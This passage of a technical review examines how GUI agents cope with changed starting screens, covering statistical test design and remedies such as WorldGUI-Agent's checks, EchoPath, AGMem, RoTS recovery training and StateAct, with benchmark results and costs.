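When there are few runs, the usual formula for a confidence interval can also understate the uncertainty in a score. If an agent succeeds three times out of three, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. In a simulation by D'Oro and colleagues with three runs per configuration, its intervals contained the true success rate only 25% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which runs from about 44% to 100% for three successes in three runs.

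For changed starts, the tester can deal with much of this by reducing each base task to one number. Let $d_i$ be the average success rate over all changed versions of task $i$, minus its success rate from the default start. With $n$ base tasks and an average difference of $\bar d$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it works equally well for one agent tested from two kinds of start. With this formula, the versions of a task no longer count separately, and a task that is hard from every start doesn't add to the error.

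### A test that could separate the explanations

No published test of changed starts appears to combine all the controls that this question needs. One that did could work as follows:

1. Choose about 100 base tasks. For each, prepare a default start, a changed start that requires a different action, and a matched start that looks different but leaves the correct action alone. Write down the usual and correct actions at the first step where they differ before running any agent.
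2. Record a successful run from the default start and replay it blindly from all three. It should succeed from the default start, fail from the changed start and usually succeed from the matched one. Replace any changed start from which the replay succeeds.
3. Run the agent ten times from each start, in random order, on a freshly reset machine and without a tutorial. Save every screenshot that the agent receives. Check that each start has loaded properly, as Bang and colleagues did by having a model compare the restored screen with the intended one.
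4. Ask people who haven't seen the tasks to attempt them, with each person seeing only one start for any task. This avoids the practice that may have helped WorldGUI's human testers.
5. Score the first action that should differ as usual, correct or something else, and note whether the agent later recovers. Record final success separately, and use the stated reasoning only to help explain wrong actions.
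6. Calculate the differences for each base task. For the confidence intervals, resample whole base tasks together with all their starts and runs. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can resample whole groups in this way.

One hundred tasks should be enough to detect a large fall. By the standard formula for comparing two success rates, about 50 tasks, run once each, give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 68% to 41%. Detecting a fall from 68% to 58% would take about 360 tasks, although repeated runs and matched tasks reduce that number. The whole test takes 3,000 runs per agent. D'Oro and colleagues report that DigiWorld takes 7,740 runs per model, which can be done in a few hours on many machines at once.

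The tester should also check the method on cases with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. Here, the tester could compare five of the default runs with the other five. For the opposite check, the tester could score an agent told to follow the default plan literally. The scoring should show that this agent repeats the usual action almost every time.

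A memorised procedure is the best explanation for much of the fall in score if the agent often repeats the usual action from the changed start and then fails, but does well from the matched start, and people do well from both. If the agent does equally badly from both altered starts and rarely repeats the usual action when it should do something else, the unfamiliar screen is a better explanation.

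The tester should decide in advance how small $r$ must be to count as negligible. If the limit is 5%, an interval for $r$ from 0 to 3% would mean that habit explains very little of the fall in score, while an interval from 0 to 40% would mean that the test was too small to show whether $r$ is negligible.

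## What makes agents act on the screen in front of them?

Agents solve more tasks when they check each planned step against the screen, but it isn't clear that this helps more with changed starts than with the default start. Zhao and colleagues removed one such check from their control program, WorldGUI-Agent. With GPT-4o, its success rate fell from 22.2% to 17.6% on tasks with changed starts, and from 43.2% to 29.7% on tasks with the default start.

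Other developers match stored procedures to the screen, train models on mistakes and recoveries, or bypass the screen by reading files directly. These remedies appear to have no WorldGUI results, so how well they work from changed starting screens has to be inferred from other tests.

### One task through WorldGUI-Agent

One of WorldGUI's tasks is to format a whole Word document into two columns. WorldGUI-Agent's planner drafted a plan that didn't select the text first. A second model call, the Planner-Critic, looks for wrong, missing or redundant steps and writes a correction. It reported a missing step and produced this plan:

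1. Click the Home tab.
2. Click in the text and press Ctrl+A to select everything.
3. Click the Layout tab.
4. Click Columns.
5. Click Two.

Word usually applies columns to the whole document when nothing is selected, so the added step may be unnecessary, but it does no harm.

Before each step, a model call named Step-Check examines the current screenshot and a list of the elements on it. It decides whether to carry out the step, rewrite it, skip it as unnecessary or mark it as already done. Suppose the user had selected all the text and opened the Columns menu before handing over to the agent. Step-Check should pass over the first four steps, since clicking Columns again would close the menu, and leave only the click on Two. If it wrongly allowed the click on Home, the menu would close, but Step-Check runs again before the next step, so the agent could still return to Layout and reopen the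 menu.

If Step-Check is inconclusive on the full screenshot, another model call chooses the relevant region. The program crops the screenshot to that region, which is at most half the original width and height, and Step-Check runs again on the crop.

The Actor-Critic compares screenshots taken before and after each action. In an Excel task, it confirmed a click on cell A18 from the highlighted cell and the reference "A18" in the corner. If an action has failed, it locates the target again and corrects the action, up to three times.

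### What each check contributes

Zhao and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. The separate rates for default and changed starts use the same calculation as before:

| Version, with GPT-4o | All tasks | Default start | Changed starts | Share of default score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 26.0% | 43.2% | 22.2% | 49% |
| Without Planner-Critic | 18.5% | 29.7% | 16.0% | 46% |
| Without Step-Check | 19.8% | 29.7% | 17.6% | 41% |
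| Without Actor-Critic | 9.7% | 13.5% | 8.8% | 35% |
| Simple planning and acting | 8.5% | 13.5% | 7.4% | 45% |

Without Step-Check, the agent lost 41% of its default score when it began from changed starts, compared with 49% with Step-Check. If Step-Check mainly helped with unexpected starting screens, removing it should have made this loss larger. After the removal, the agent lost 15 of its 48 default successes and 23 of its 111 changed-start successes, and the difference between these relative losses could be chance. Step-Check therefore helped from both default and changed starts, but these results don't show that it helped more from changed ones.

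Acting on the current screen should help from any starting screen, because a program may have kept its previous settings and the agent's own mistakes can put the machine in states not covered by its plan.

The Actor-Critic made the largest difference, but it also gives the agent extra attempts. Testing a version that retries failed actions without comparing screenshots would show how much of the gain comes from the comparison. Reporting results by type of changed start would also help, because Step-Check should matter most when repeating a completed step would undo it.

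### Procedures are still useful

If agents follow known procedures too closely, one possible remedy is to give them less guidance. But the GPT-4o agent did worse without the tutorial, as mentioned earlier, solving 16 of the 56 default tasks instead of 24:

| Application | Solved with subtitles | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 5 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Word | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Excel | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
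| Acrobat | 4 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| VS Code | 5 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

The counts for each application are too small to compare, but the overall loss suggests that the tutorial gave the agent useful knowledge, such as which menu contains a command. The same steps may mislead an agent that starts from a changed screen, which is a reason to check them against that screen rather than discard them.

### Matching a stored procedure to the screen

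*EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) turns successful runs into procedures an agent can reuse. Each procedure contains the actions, the conditions under which they apply, and small pictures of the buttons the agent clicked. It also marks which typed text may change, such as a client's name, so the same steps can be used for a similar request.

Before each click, the program searches the current screenshot for the stored picture of the target, at sizes from half to double the original. Let $\gamma_1$ be the similarity of the best match, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma_2$ that of the best match elsewhere on the screen. EchoPath clicks only if

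$$\gamma_1 \ge 0.78 \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma_1-\gamma_2 \ge 0.02.$$

The second condition guards against clicking the wrong one of two nearly identical icons.

When matching fails but the step still seems right, a model looks for the target or closes whatever is covering it. When the procedure no longer fits, for example because the wrong application is open, the model plans from the current screen and may use the old procedure as a guide. *ActionEngine* (2026) describes a similar agent, which runs a prepared plan and returns to observing and reasoning step by step after an error. In *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026), stored skills also include rules for recovering when the screen isn't in the expected state.

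Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues built procedures from 159 OSWorld-Verified tasks that an agent had solved, then repeated the tasks at a lower screen resolution. With GPT-5.5, EchoPath solved 145 of them (91.2%). Synapse, an earlier method that shows the model a past run as an example and lets it make a new plan, solved 91.8%. These rates aren't comparable with ordinary OSWorld scores, because an agent had already solved every task once.

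The new resolution moved or resized the buttons but didn't change which steps the tasks needed. The result therefore shows that EchoPath can find its targets again, but not whether it can detect when a step is no longer appropriate. In a separate test on saved screenshots, EchoPath's check of the starting screen rejected only 39 of 50 unsuitable starts. Most of those screenshots came from a different application, which should be easier to detect than an open menu.

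If the PDF task starts with the File menu already open and the starting check lets the procedure through, EchoPath will find the word File and click it, which closes the menu. It then won't find "Export to PDF", so the model will step in. The model's instructions explicitly allow it to reopen an earlier menu, so the agent can recover after a wasted click.

An agent is less likely to recover when repeating a step leaves the later buttons in place. If someone has already added an item to the shopping basket, an agent following a memorised procedure may add another and continue to the checkout, because each button it looks for is still on the screen.

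### Stored screenshots can mislead

EchoPath uses its stored pictures to aim clicks, whereas other systems show past screenshots to the model and let it decide what to do. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* tested this on 316 OSWorld tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. An AI judge then labelled each failure, using more than one label where necessary:

| Memory | Success | Misread the screen | Missed a hidden operation | Missed the intended target |
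|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| Full method, AGMem | 27.2% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots slightly reduced misreading but made the agent worse at finding commands inside menus and at clicking accurately. The researchers think irrelevant details distracted it. In one task, the agent had to add a "dissolve" transition to a slide using a small icon in the right-hand sidebar. A full screenshot showed the icon among many other controls, while a crop showed mainly the sidebar.

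Besides using crops, AGMem retrieves only memories that match the current part of the task, and a model checks before each action whether the agent has gone wrong. If it has, AGMem blocks the action and retrieves examples of recovery. These additions more than halved the rate of misreading but raised success by only 1.4 percentage points, or about four tasks. Most failed tasks were labelled with several problems, so fixing one often wasn't enough. On 50 web tasks, success was 2.0% whether the agent used no memory, full screenshots or AGMem.

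The study also defines "memory over-following", in which an agent acts on a memorised procedure from a different task. For example, an agent working in LibreOffice might retrieve steps for VS Code and repeatedly try to open that program. The study doesn't report how often this happened, though that figure would be the most direct evidence of whether visual memory makes the problem worse.

### Training on mistakes and recoveries

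Models can also learn to respond to an unexpected screen. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, which introduced GUI-RobustEval, also describes a training method called Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis, or RoTS. It generates runs in which an agent goes wrong and then recovers:

1. An agent attempts a task four times, and a judge model marks each run.
2. From a successful run, the program picks a screen on which the agent is likely to make a mistake, and starts a new run there.
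3. From a failed run, another model finds the mistake by comparing it with related runs and writes advice. A recovery agent continues from that point with the advice.
4. The program carries out steps 2 and 3 up to 32 times.

To choose a screen in step 2, the program calculates a fragility score:

$$f_i=(1-r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V_{p(i)}+1)}{V_i+1}}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the share of the agent's proposed actions on screen $i$ that a model judges correct. $V_i$ is the number of runs the program has already started from that screen, and $V_{p(i)}$ is the corresponding number for the screen before it. The constant $c$, set at 0.25, controls how strongly the score favours less explored screens.

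The model is trained to produce only the actions judged correct, but the history still includes earlier mistakes. In one example, an agent tried to set an image's hue to 5.5, but the text it typed was added to the existing number, so the box showed 55155.9. The correct next action is to select the whole number so that typing replaces it. To learn this, the model has to rely on the screenshot rather than its record of having typed 5.5.

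The clearest evidence comes from four versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, each trained on 100,000 steps:

| Training data | Acknowledged an earlier mistake | Completed the task after a mistake | OSWorld success | Solved in all four OSWorld runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human runs, no recoveries | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| Human runs, 10% human recoveries | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
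| Human runs, 10% RoTS recoveries | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| RoTS runs, 10% RoTS recoveries | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% | 14.1% |

Replacing the human recoveries with RoTS ones changed only a tenth of the data but raised the success rate after a mistake from 11.5% to 19.5%. The researchers think human recoveries are less useful as examples because people make different mistakes from agents.

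When recovery data made up 30% of the training steps, the OSWorld success rate fell to 14.8%, lower than with no recovery data. Even the final models sometimes corrected themselves unnecessarily. In a shopping task, one mistook a partly loaded page for the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued.

With 800,000 training steps, the larger model, RoTS-32B, solved 47.4% of OSWorld tasks on average and 33.8% in all four runs. OpenCUA-32B, another open model of the same size, solved 34.1% and 15.5%. RoTS-32B improved least on runs in which an agent had failed to stop after finishing. It completed 17.4% of these, compared with an average of 11.1% for five other agents.

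That weakness matters when some steps are already done on the changed starting screen. RoTS also trains the model with a record of its own mistakes, but an agent that starts with a menu already open has no record of how the menu was opened. It is unclear whether the training carries over to that situation.

### Reading the program instead of the screen

An open File menu is a problem only for an agent that uses the menu. In *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), the main agent has a command line, Python and a file editor, but no mouse. To check a total in a spreadsheet, it opens the file in Python and reads the cell. This shows whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number, which can look the same in a screenshot.

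A second agent uses the mouse and screenshots for subtasks that can't be done through code. The main agent used it in 28 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks. When the main agent reports that a task is finished, a separate model inspects the saved result without seeing the main agent's account of its work. In one case, this model found that a calendar had only 8 of the 14 required events. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that screen-only agents often skip this kind of check and declare success because the interface looks right.

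With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct fully completed 26.9% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks, compared with 20.6% for the same model using screenshots, a difference of about seven tasks. On the shorter tasks in OSWorld-Verified, the two scored almost the same, at 78.4% and 77.3%. With only a command line, the model completed 15.7% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, fewer than with screenshots.

StateAct would probably pass many of WorldGUI's tasks even when the starting screen changes. A script that merges cells A1 to K1 works the same way no matter which tab is open or which row is selected. As with the command-line agents described earlier, success would show only that those tasks don't require reading the screen.

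This approach loses some information that only the screen provides. Yang, Jian and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no advantage when the result is visual, as in image editing or page layout. It may also miss unsaved work. If the user has typed three paragraphs without saving, a script that edits the file could leave them out because they exist only on the screen.

The final check passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It can detect a missing file or unsaved change, but if it misinterprets the task as the main agent did, it will accept the same wrong answer.

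### What the remedies cost

The developers report resource use in different units, so the figures are comparable only within each row. Tokens are the units of text and image data that a model processes.

| Remedy | Reported cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| WorldGUI-Agent | 129.6 seconds for one Windows Settings task | Agent S2: 108.6 seconds |
| EchoPath with GPT-5.5 | Median of 20,370 tokens and 127.5 seconds per repeated task | Synapse: 586,386 tokens and 315.7 seconds |
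| StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 | About $7.80 per task | Same model with screenshots: about $72 |
| RoTS | $48,100 to generate the training data | None reported |

EchoPath saves nothing unless a task recurs, and the first run used a median of about 572,000 tokens. RoTS, by contrast, needs substantial resources at the start but no extra model calls while the agent is working. The consistency gate described earlier needed about two extra queries for every action.

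StateAct cost less even though it took more model turns per task (155 compared with 103), probably because few of those turns involved screenshots. The $72 figure comes from OSWorld 2.0's developers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the cost gap.

In the Settings task, WorldGUI-Agent's checks took about 77 of the 130 seconds. Step-Check averaged about six seconds, and choosing the action took another seven, so the screenshot was about 13 seconds old by the time the agent clicked. To deal with such delays, *One Step, Four Clocks* proposes Chronotope, a system that keeps monitoring the screen while the agent decides and updates the unfinished decision if something relevant changes.
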